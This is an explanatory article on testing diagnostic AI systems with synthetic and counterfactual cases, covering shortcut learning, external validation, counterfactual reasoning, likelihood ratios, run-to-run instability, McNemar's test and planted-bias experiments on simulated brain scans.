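# Testing AI diagnostic systems with synthetic and counterfactual cases: planted bias, outliers, noise and altered symptoms

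## Why diagnostic AI is tested on constructed cases

A diagnostic AI system takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray, laboratory results or a description of symptoms, and returns a diagnosis or a probability of disease. Developers usually test such a system on the records of past patients whose diagnoses doctors have already settled. Researchers also use constructed cases, which are simulated, generated, edited or written to have a known property. That property might be a misleading mark in the corner of an image, a disease missing from the training data, or a symptom that appears in only one of two versions of a patient's story.

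### The systems under test

Some diagnostic systems classify images. The neural network in Rajpurkar and colleagues' *CheXNet* (2017) takes a chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. Commercial software now does similar work. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a product that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). These include lung nodules and pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

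Other systems work from the hospital record. Hundreds of US hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a response to infection that damages the organs. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version uses data including the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs and medication.

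Language models, the technology behind chatbots, read the patient's story as text. In Microsoft's MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the favoured diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right about 83% of the time, against about 36% for physicians with access to reference material, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report. One patient had months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated a nerve disorder, while MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

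### Measuring accuracy on held-out cases

Developers usually test a classifier by splitting their data at random. They train the system on one part and compare its answers on the held-out part with the reference diagnoses, which are treated as correct. For a language model that somebody else trained, a collection of past cases like the 304 from the journal serves much the same purpose as the held-out part.

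Counting right answers can mislead. Suppose 100 patients have a chest X-ray, 20 of them have pneumonia, and a system gives each X-ray a high, middle or low score.

| Score | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 4 |
| Middle | 6 | 16 |
| Low | 2 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

If doctors treat high and middle scores as alarms, the system catches 18 of the 20 patients with pneumonia. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it catches, is 90%. It clears 60 of the 80 patients without pneumonia, so its specificity is 75%. It is right about 78 of the 100 patients, while clearing everybody would be right about 80. If only high scores count as alarms, sensitivity drops to 60% and specificity rises to 95%.

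The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, does not depend on the score at which doctors set the alarm. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The patient with pneumonia scores higher in 1,272 of them and the scores tie in 264, so the AUC is (1,272 + 132) / 1,600, or about 0.88. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

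### What held-out cases leave out

Held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, so they carry the same biases. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reproduced the CheXNet network and trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals was 0.931. But 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network, which they trained to recognise the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each, helped by a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture.

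The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH, so much of the 0.931 very likely came from telling the hospitals apart. At a third institution, in Indiana, it was 0.815. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold low enough to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set. At that threshold, specificity was 70.6% on the pooled held-out X-rays and 23.0% in Indiana, where the network would have raised a false alarm for roughly three in four people without pneumonia.

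A shortcut is a feature a model uses that predicts the label in the data but isn't evidence of the disease, such as the metal token. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues use a toy example to show why held-out data cannot expose a shortcut. They trained a network to sort stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions. On test images with the same layout, a rule based on position gives the same answers as a rule based on shape. The network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing only when the shapes moved.

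Testing at other hospitals is an obvious remedy, and it catches many problems. The sepsis model's maker reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports individual outside results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The second version did better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, but its performance still varied a lot between institutions.

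A lower score at a new hospital doesn't show why the model did worse, however, and a shortcut can still work there. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model that relies on sex will look competent in both.

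Diagnostic systems are hard to test on rare diseases because too few cases are available. Even for pneumonia, which is not rare, the Indiana set had only 39 cases among its 3,807 X-rays, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. For rare diseases, Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024) note in *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* that a test set would have to be very large, usually larger than anyone can collect, and they mention synthetic cases as one way to fill it.

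No collection of past patients, however large, contains the same patient twice with one detail changed. The scurvy patient ate little fruit and had bleeding gums. The journal's cases cannot show whether MAI-DxO would still have answered "scurvy" for a patient with the same history but healthy gums. A researcher can find out by rewriting the case. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning they differ in one chosen detail, and the researcher checks whether the answer changes when it should.

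### Bias, noise and outliers

A bias is a systematic error. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, call a dataset unbiased when the joint distribution P(X, Y) of its inputs X and labels Y matches the real-world distribution, meaning that each kind of image appears with each diagnosis as often in the data as in reality. A dataset can be biased because some patients were more likely than others to be included, or because annotators labelled some groups differently.

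A single chest X-ray can have several problems at once: a metal token in the corner, grain across the whole image, and a patient with a disease that no training image showed.

If most training X-rays with the token were labeled as pneumonia, the data contain a bias. That bias becomes a shortcut only if the model uses it. A planted bias is one that researchers insert on purpose to see whether a model learns it.

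Noise is variation that carries no information about the disease, such as grain in an image. Labels can be noisy too, for instance when a tired annotator occasionally clicks the wrong box. Whether variation is noise or bias depends on the rest of the dataset. If the grain came from portable machines that doctors used mainly for the sickest patients, it would predict illness and count as a bias.

An X-ray showing a disease the system wasn't trained on is an outlier, a case far from its training data. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise three chest diseases and then showed them X-rays of six others. When one of the six appeared alone, the networks tended to report "no disease". This matters in practice because some serious conditions, such as air in the space between the lungs, are missing from all the commonly used chest X-ray databases. A single outlier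 does not mean that the system has stopped working for other patients. Dombrowski and colleagues contrast outliers with drift, a form of distribution shift in which the patients or the machines change over time and the developers may need to retrain the model.

A good system would ignore the token, give the same answer despite the grain as long as the picture is readable, and pass the case with the unknown disease to a doctor. Because the correct response differs in each case, a test has to specify it in advance.

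### Four ways to make a case

Researchers can simulate a case from physics and anatomy. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (Sizikova, Badal and colleagues, 2024), a review by FDA scientists, describes the two digital models this requires, one of the patient and one of the scanner. To make a simulated mammogram, for instance, a researcher puts a mass of a chosen size into a digital breast, and a program computes the image the scanner would produce. The researcher knows the correct answer exactly, having put the mass there, but the image may not be realistic.

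Learned generators are trained on existing images instead. A generative adversarial network consists of one network that produces images and another that is trained to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. Either can produce images of a rare disease on request, but the reference diagnosis is then only the label the researcher requested. Nobody placed a lesion in the image, and the generator may have learned the biases of its training images. DeGrave and colleagues observed such biases when they trained generators to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into X-rays with it. The generators changed the lungs, as intended, but they also frequently added or removed the markers that identify the left or right side of the body.

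An edited case keeps nearly all of the real patient's data. In another experiment, DeGrave and colleagues swapped those side markers between X-rays. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size. The original diagnosis still holds if the edit doesn't change the signs of disease, which is easy to accept for a marker but harder for a shadow in the lung. The original diagnosis may also be wrong. A biopsy or long follow-up would settle it, as Sourlos and colleagues point out, but many datasets have neither, and their makers rely on agreement among the doctors who read the images.

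Finally, a doctor can write a vignette by hand, a short description of a patient that serves as a test question. The doctor chooses the diagnosis, and other doctors can check that the details support it. In any invented consultation, though, the details may support more than one diagnosis, and whether the others count as correct can change the size of a result. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared a system called Doctorina with eight physicians on 150 synthetic consultations in Polish. Doctorina's first choice matched the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases, and the physicians' did in 57.0%. When a match with one of the reference alternatives also counted, the figures were 97.3% and 85.0%, which reduced the gap from 25.0 to 12.3 percentage points.

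### Sampled cases and cases found by searching

Researchers also have to decide which cases to make. They can set a rule beforehand, such as moving the token on every held-out X-ray, and run the system on all the resulting cases or a random sample. The share of failures then estimates how often the system fails on cases of that kind, but not how often such cases occur in a clinic.

The other option is to search for failures by changing a case until the system gets it wrong. The resulting adversarial case proves that a failure exists, which may be all a safety team wants to know. But adversarial cases don't give a failure rate, because the search discards the cases the system got right. They are also a poor basis for comparing systems if the researchers searched against only one, since the cases will be hardest for that system.

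### Origins in the testing of language software

Much of this method was developed outside medicine. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers check what a program does with a given input without examining how it works inside. Their method, CheckList, starts with simple examples that any competent system should get right. It adds invariance tests, in which a change such as a typing error should not affect the answer, and directional tests, in which a change should shift the answer in a known direction. These two kinds of test need no labelled data because they compare the system's answers before and after the change. Testers can write cases from scratch, fill in templates, or alter existing text.

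Software that did well on standard benchmarks still made errors on these tests. One commercial program for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed on 76.4% of a set of simple negated sentences like "I didn't love the food". Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the result in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases across five programs. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

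In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test questions, usually to change the right answer. A model counts as consistent only if it answers every version in the set correctly. On ten language datasets, performance fell by as much as 25%. The experts edited without consulting any model's answers, so that the sets would not be biased towards one model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues acknowledged that a contrast set can reveal faults but cannot confirm that a model has none, since nobody can write every possible variation.

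van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, brought the approach to hospital notes. They took 9,829 real admission notes, changed the stated age, gender or ethnicity, and compared the diagnoses and risks of death that three language models predicted. Unlike Ribeiro's team, they decided not to score the answers as right or wrong. A hospital record shows only one of the courses that a patient's care could have taken, they argued, and the recorded diagnoses may contain the very biases under study. They could therefore measure how far a single word moved a prediction, but not whether the new prediction was more accurate than the old one.

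## What a changed answer can and cannot prove

Van Aken's team changed one word of an admission note to see how a model responds to that word. Running the model twice is enough to measure this, but estimating how a patient of another gender would have fared also requires assumptions about how the disease works. Many systems also occasionally change their answer when the case stays the same, so a changed answer may be due to chance.

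### The model and the patient

Suppose a patient with pneumonia has a temperature of 39°C and a high level of C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation. A tester deletes only the fever from the record. Running the model on the edited record shows what it outputs for that record, but not what this patient would have been like without the fever, including whether the C-reactive protein would still have been high.

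In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs given to the algorithm, using a separate symbol for each. The inputs cause the output because the program computes the output from them. Changing an input and rerunning the program therefore measures a causal effect, and the tester doesn't need to know whether fever and C-reactive protein have a common cause.

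Comparing real patients is less reliable than editing a case, even when the question is about the model. Janzing and colleagues describe a program that returns its first input and ignores its second, though the two always match in the data. Suppose the first input is fever and the second is a raised C-reactive protein. Patients with the raised protein get a different output from patients without it, so an analyst who only compared patients would wrongly conclude that the program uses the protein. Editing the protein alone leaves the output unchanged, which correctly shows that the program ignores it.

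No one can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that this limits even randomised trials. If equal proportions die with and without the treatment, the trial can't show how many deaths the treatment caused, because some treated patients who died might have lived without it, and some who survived might have died without it.

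It can be dangerous to assume that a factor affects a patient the way it affects a model's answer. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, note that people with asthma who went to hospital with pneumonia died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. A model trained on such records learns to treat asthma as protective. If a tester adds asthma to a record and the predicted risk falls, the tester has measured the model correctly, but asthma still makes pneumonia more likely. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) says that an input's effect on a model's output generally does not show causation in real life.

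### Pearl's three steps

The standard method for questions about the patient comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer*, set out three steps:

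1. Abduction: use the observed facts about this patient to work out the background factors.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question with the chosen value, which cuts that variable off from its usual causes.
3. Prediction: compute the other variables from the altered equations and the same background factors.

*Bridging the gap between hepatocellular carcinoma management guidelines and personalised medicine* applies these steps to individual patients with liver cancer, for instance to estimate how long a patient would survive after surgery.

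For the patient with pneumonia, assume that only infection causes fever or raises C-reactive protein, and that a fever-reducing drug can suppress the fever. Abduction establishes that the patient has an infection and has taken no drug. Action sets the fever to absent, regardless of the infection. Prediction then leaves the C-reactive protein high, because the infection is still there. On this reading, the edited record, with no fever and a high protein level, describes a patient whose fever somebody has suppressed, and the diagnosis is still pneumonia.

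A tester who expected the diagnosis to change was probably imagining a different patient, one who has no fever because she is less ill. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalizes this reasoning. In a backtracking counterfactual, the equations stay fixed and the background factors change only as much as needed to produce the new value. The infection would then be milder or absent, and the C-reactive protein would also be lower. On this reading, the tester made a mistake by leaving the protein high.

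The choice of reading changes the numbers as well. von Kügelgen and colleagues use a model with three variables, which one could think of as severity of infection (X), temperature (Y) and heart rate (Z) on arbitrary scales:

X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃

The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background factors U₁, U₂ and U₃ must be 1, 1 and −1. If Y had been 3, Pearl's three steps would keep X at 1 and give Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If a more severe infection explains the whole rise in temperature, X becomes 2 and Z becomes 4. If X and U₂ each explain half of the rise, Z is 3.5. If the background factors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the average Z among all cases with Y = 3 is 4.5. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the causal model, including how the background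 factors enter it.

Richens and colleagues note that data alone generally cannot supply those details, so they took them from a model of how diseases produce symptoms. They assumed that each disease a patient has will cause a given symptom unless it fails to by chance, and that one cause is enough. They could then calculate how many of the patient's symptoms they would expect to disappear if a doctor cured a particular disease. An elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue may well have emphysema, but curing it would probably not remove those symptoms, so angina is a better diagnosis. Ranking diseases by counterfactual measures of this kind gave 77.26% accuracy on 1,671 vignettes. Ranking them by probability with the same disease model gave 72.52%, and 44 doctors averaged 71.40%.

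A tester often can't edit an image without a causal model, because a patient's sex isn't confined to one part of an X-ray the way fever is confined to one line in a record. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, assume that an image depends on one attribute, such as sex or self-reported race, and on other factors that are independent of it. They train a diffusion model to redraw each image with that attribute changed and the other factors kept the same, then test whether a diagnostic model's predictions differ between the two versions. On synthetic benchmarks, the method flagged 96.1% of biased models, but also 22.0% of fair ones. The assumption of independence is doubtful for sex, which affects the size of the heart and lungs. A changed answer is therefore weaker evidence of bias here than after an edit to a single typed word.

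Richens and colleagues intervened on a disease and calculated what would happen to the symptoms. In the equations of Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, setting an effect to a new value leaves its cause unchanged, so intervening on a symptom does not change the disease. Paracetamol, for example, lowers a fever without curing pneumonia. A tester who removes a symptom and expects a new diagnosis therefore cannot justify that expectation by calling the edit an intervention. The tester needs to use Bayes' rule to work out which disease is more common among patients whose records look like the edited one.

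### Why removing a symptom may leave the diagnosis standing

Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how often it occurs in patients with A, divided by how often it occurs in patients with B. The absence of the finding has its own ratio: how often patients with A lack it, divided by how often patients with B lack it. Bayes' rule is then a multiplication:

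odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Medical papers usually compare people who have a disease with people who don't. For that comparison, *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* gives the ratio as sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive test result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative one. The arithmetic is the same for two competing diseases.

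Let the rest of the record make A four times as likely as B.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds of A over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | none | 4:1 | 80% |
| Present | 3 | 12:1 | 92% |
| Absent, weak evidence against A | 0.5 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Absent, strong evidence against A | 0.1 | 0.4:1 | 29% |

The findings in the last two rows support A equally when present, but removing them should lead to different answers. If 60% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B have the finding, the ratio is 60/20 = 3 when it is present and 40/80 = 0.5 when it is absent. A remains the better answer after the tester removes the finding, so a system is right to keep it. If the figures are 93% and 31%, the ratio is still 3 when the finding is present, but it falls to 7/69, or about 0.1, when the finding is absent. B is then the better answer, and the system should change its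 diagnosis.

When the rest of the record favours A over B by 4:1, the absence of a finding overturns the diagnosis only if its likelihood ratio is below 1/4. Many findings that doctors consider useful are weaker than that. *Clinical classification in low back pain*, which draws diagnostic rules from systematic reviews, accepted a ratio of 0.5 or less as sufficient to rule out a disorder. The rest of the record matters just as much. If it had favoured A by only 1.5:1, a ratio of 0.5 would have reduced the odds to 0.75:1, a 43% probability of A, making B more likely.

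The ratio should also come from patients who resemble the edited case in other respects. Fever and C-reactive protein tend to rise together, so the absence of fever may be stronger or weaker evidence in a patient with high C-reactive protein than in patients generally. Few published ratios are that specific, so testers often have to rely on doctors' judgement.

A tester who marks a system wrong for keeping its answer therefore needs a reason to believe that the edit changed the correct answer. Language models are often poor at writing such edits. In *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), six models produced 900 altered versions of medical questions, and only 228 (25.3%) were valid. Of the 672 failures, 385 did not change the correct answer and 175 changed the case too drastically. Testers who used these versions without checking them would count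 many correct answers as errors.

If a system reports probabilities, a tester can check for the fall from 92% to 67% even though the top diagnosis stays the same. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) made a similar check on five language models, using 86 records from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients. It counted a change as strong if the correct diagnosis's score moved by at least 0.5 log-probability units, its margin moved by at least 1.0, or its rank changed. In the group of records that responded most, 45.0% of comparisons showed a strong change, but the diagnosis changed rank in only 12.5%. In the group that responded least often by rank, the figures were 11.6% and 0.7%. A test that recorded only the order of the diagnoses would have missed most of these strong changes.

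*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that uses the same measurement. Several language models act as specialists who remove or alter a finding and record how much the probability of a diagnosis changes. The system uses these shifts to decide between competing diagnoses. The shifts show which findings the model relies on, but establishing that it gives each finding the right weight would require a comparison with likelihood ratios from patients.

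### Why invariance tests need directional tests

A program that answers "pneumonia" to every case passes every invariance test. Testers can change the patient's name, add typing errors or move the metal token on the X-ray, and the answer stays the same. Its flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes, is therefore zero. A compressed language model can also have a misleadingly low flip rate.

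A directional test catches a program that never changes its diagnosis, because some of the edits should change it. But a system that changes its answer after every edit would pass a directional test that checks only for a change, though it would fail invariance tests. Testers can partly fix this by requiring the new answer to be correct as well as different.

*MamaBench* (2026), a set of paired cases about maternal and child health, precisely defines the failure that invariance tests cannot detect. A model shows "diagnostic fixation" if it diagnoses the original case correctly but gives the same diagnosis after an edit changes the correct answer. This definition excludes models that misdiagnose the original case and models that switch to a third, wrong diagnosis after the edit. Some studies report a related score called the bias trap rate.

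Scoring the original and edited versions separately can hide fixation. A model that ignores the deciding finding may get every original case right and every edited case wrong, and so score 50%. Its robust accuracy, the share of pairs where it gets both versions right, is zero. A model that guesses between the two diagnoses at random would also score 50% on single cases, but would get both versions right in about a quarter of the pairs.

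### Answers that change by themselves

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same case can produce different answers. Suppose a model gives its main answer in 90% of runs and one other answer in the remaining 10%. Two runs of the same case will then differ with probability 18% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). In general, if a model gives one of two answers with probability p, two runs will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If a tester ran each original case once and each edited case once, the flip rate would be 18% even if the edits had no effect.

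The remedy is to run the unchanged cases repeatedly and measure how often the answers differ. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with a language model that works through a case in stages, from triage to prescribing and documentation. They ran each of 16 synthetic vignettes ten times and compared six yes-or-no decisions across every pair of runs. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's disclosed size nor its maker predicted it.

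Most of the disagreement came from a few difficult decisions. Of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, 75 gave the same result in all ten runs. An average baseline can therefore be too high for clear cases and too low for borderline ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a separate baseline for each type of decision, measured on the same cases as the flip rate.

Testers can reduce the randomness, though not always to zero. Many language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words. At temperature 0, three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer gave the same answer every time a case was repeated. A model on an outside company's servers still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer of five runs removed 39% of the disagreement between the main model's answers. But if a hospital runs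 the model with randomness switched on, a test at temperature 0 or with majority votes examines a different system from the one the hospital uses.

A small pilot for the same study shows how easily a tester could claim a demographic effect without good evidence. The pilot compared six decisions in each of four vignettes, or 24 decisions per edit. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of the 24 decisions, while repeating the original description changed 5. The researchers also found that the prompt for the prescribing stage had extra wording in the reference run, which affects both counts because both are based on comparisons with that run. They claimed no demographic effect.

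However, a flip rate close to the baseline doesn't prove that the edit had no effect. If the edit lowers the probability of the main answer from 90% to 80%, the expected flip rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. Two runs of the original case give different answers 18% of the time, and two runs of the edited case do so 32% of the time, for an average of 25%. The 10-point change in probability raises the flip rate above that average by only its square, 0.1² = 1 percentage point. If the edit instead raises the probability from 80% to 90%, the expected flip rate is again 26%, but the baseline on the original case is 32%. A tester who measured only that baseline would find fewer changes with the edit than without it, and might conclude that the edit had no effect.

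Repeated runs do not control for the effect of wording. Every edit alters the wording of a case as well as its meaning, and a model may react to the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 questions from a medical exam dataset, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is poor evidence of sensitivity to gender in particular.

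They then revisited *MedPerturb*, an earlier study which reported that changes of gender and style influenced language models' treatment decisions. For each edit they wrote a paraphrase that altered about the same share of the text. The shares had to match because, on one question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%. Compared with the paraphrases, the edits had a significant effect in only 5 of 120 tests, all involving one edit that made the patient's language more colourful. A comparison with repeated runs alone would have suggested more effects. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded the variation between runs, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

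The paraphrase baseline can also hide a real effect, because a paraphrase that alters the meaning of a case raises the baseline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical case is guaranteed to keep its meaning, since a small change may make a patient sound less reliable or a symptom less severe. Their medical datasets were small, too. The results show that earlier evidence for the effects was weaker than it seemed, but a larger test could still find some of them.

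### Counting the changes in each direction

A flip rate counts all changes alike, whichever direction they go. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, and McNemar's test checks whether they do. It applies to paired answers in two categories, such as right and wrong, and ignores pairs in which both answers are in the same category.

Suppose a tester adds typing errors to 200 cases and compares the system's answers before and after. In 20 pairs, or 10%, one answer is right and the other wrong. If the typing errors made no difference, each of these 20 would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If 15 went from right to wrong and 5 the other way, that would be reasonable evidence that the errors do harm, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. With a split of 12 to 8, the share of changed pairs would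 still be 10%, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 50% of the time, so the test would give no reason to blame the typing errors.

The test needs at least six changed pairs to bring the probability below the conventional 5%, even if all of them go the same way. With four, as could happen in the pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the lowest possible value is 12.5%. Ten runs of one vignette do not count as ten pairs, because they all depend on the same text. The tester should first reduce them to one result per vignette, for instance by majority vote.

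McNemar's test can also miss effects that cancel out. An edit to the patient's age might make a system more cautious about chest pain and less cautious about headaches, leaving equal numbers of changes in each direction. To find such effects, a tester would have to run each version of each case many times and estimate the effect for each case separately.

If a system gives probabilities, the direction in which they shift can reveal effects that rarely change an answer. Yang and colleagues gave a language model short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a highly significant shift across 4,472 biographies. But these edits changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model usually gave its answer too high a probability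 for such a shift to change it. The same shift could change the answer in a borderline case.

### Whether a failure exists and how often it occurs

A test without any failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a system fails on a share p of cases, the probability that it passes n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 40 cases, this is 5% when p is about 7%, so passing all 40 rules out only failure rates above about 7%, at 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, which here gives 7.5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure.

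The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the tester drew them at random. Forty rewordings of one vignette may show that the system handles that vignette well, but they contain almost no information about other patients.

Searching for failures is much better at finding rare ones than trying a few cases at random, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose a system fails on one in 1,000 possible rewordings of a case. A tester who tries 40 at random has about a 4% chance of seeing a failure, while a program that tries 5,000 at random has a more than 99% chance. A search that learns from earlier attempts may need far fewer. Either search would very probably also find a failure if the system failed on one rewording in ten, so finding one doesn't show how common failures are.

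If a system's answers vary between runs, the tester should also rerun the failing case. A model may recommend sending a patient home in one run out of ten and calling an ambulance in the other nine. That is dangerous if thousands of patients use the system, but the bad answer is not what the model usually gives. Because the tester picked the case for its bad result, only new runs give a fair estimate of how often the failure recurs.

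To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to define a population of cases and sample from it in a known way. Suppose a system misses 20% of pneumonia cases without fever and 1% of those with fever. A test set with equal numbers of each would show a failure rate of 10.5%. In a clinic where 5% of pneumonia patients have no fever, the system would miss about 2% of cases. In a nursing home where 30% have no fever, it would miss 6.7%. Each rate is correct for its own population, and they differ only because the proportion of cases without fever differs.

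Bellibatlu and colleagues chose their 16 vignettes to include clear, intermediate and borderline cases, and they state that their results do not extend to a wider population without a defined sampling process. An earlier run on four vignettes gave a self-disagreement rate of 13.6%, compared with 8.7% for the 16. A tester planning a study that needed 25 changed pairs would have included 184 vignettes based on the first rate and 289 based on the second.

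## Experiments that plant bias and label errors in the data

Zech's team found strong signs that their pneumonia network used the hospital as a shortcut, but they couldn't train it on the same patients with the shortcut removed. Researchers who plant a bias can make that comparison by training the same network on two datasets that are identical except for the bias. They can then attribute any difference in its errors to the bias.

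### A planted bias in simulated brain scans

Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, planted bias in synthetic brain scans. Their tool, SimBA, creates the scans by deforming a template, which is a magnetic resonance image of an average brain. To keep the deformations realistic, they aligned scans of 50 real people to the template, fitted a statistical model to the shape changes this required, and drew new changes from the model.

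Each simulated subject has a deformation of the whole brain that makes it look different from the others. A local change in the left insular cortex determines whether the subject counts as diseased. Some subjects also have a bias feature, a local change elsewhere in the brain that is unrelated to the disease.

The researchers made 2,002 subjects, 1,000 with the disease and 1,002 without. They gave the bias feature to 70% of the diseased subjects and 30% of the healthy ones. A rule that labels subjects as diseased if they have the feature and healthy if they don't would be right about 700 diseased subjects and 701 healthy ones, or 70% of the total, without using the insular cortex.

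They then made three versions of the dataset with the same subjects and the same disease. One had no bias feature. In the "near" version the feature was in the left putamen, next to the diseased region, and in the "far" version it was in the opposite hemisphere. They also matched the sizes of the other deformations across groups, since the network might otherwise have exploited an unintended difference. They trained the same network on each version from the same five sets of starting weights, and the table gives averages over the five runs. No subject has the feature in the no-bias version, so its "with feature" rows refer to the subjects who have it in the other two.

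| | No bias | Near bias | Far bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.8% | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| Sensitivity, with feature | 85.4% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Sensitivity, without feature | 86.5% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| False alarms among healthy, with feature | 15.3% | 26.8% | 19.4% |
| False alarms among healthy, without feature | 16.4% | 7.8% | 8.6% |

The near bias raised overall accuracy by almost three percentage points, but the network missed 26.5% of diseased subjects without the feature, up from 13.5%. Stanley and colleagues report that the gap in sensitivity between the groups grew by 22 points, though the averages in the table give 21. The gap grew by 17 points with the far bias.

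Overall accuracy did not reveal this because the test scans had the same 70/30 split as the training scans. The network's accuracy rose by about 8.5 points on the roughly 70% of subjects for whom the feature pointed to the right diagnosis, and fell by about 12 points on the other 30%, for whom it pointed to the wrong one. Overall accuracy still rose because the first group was larger.

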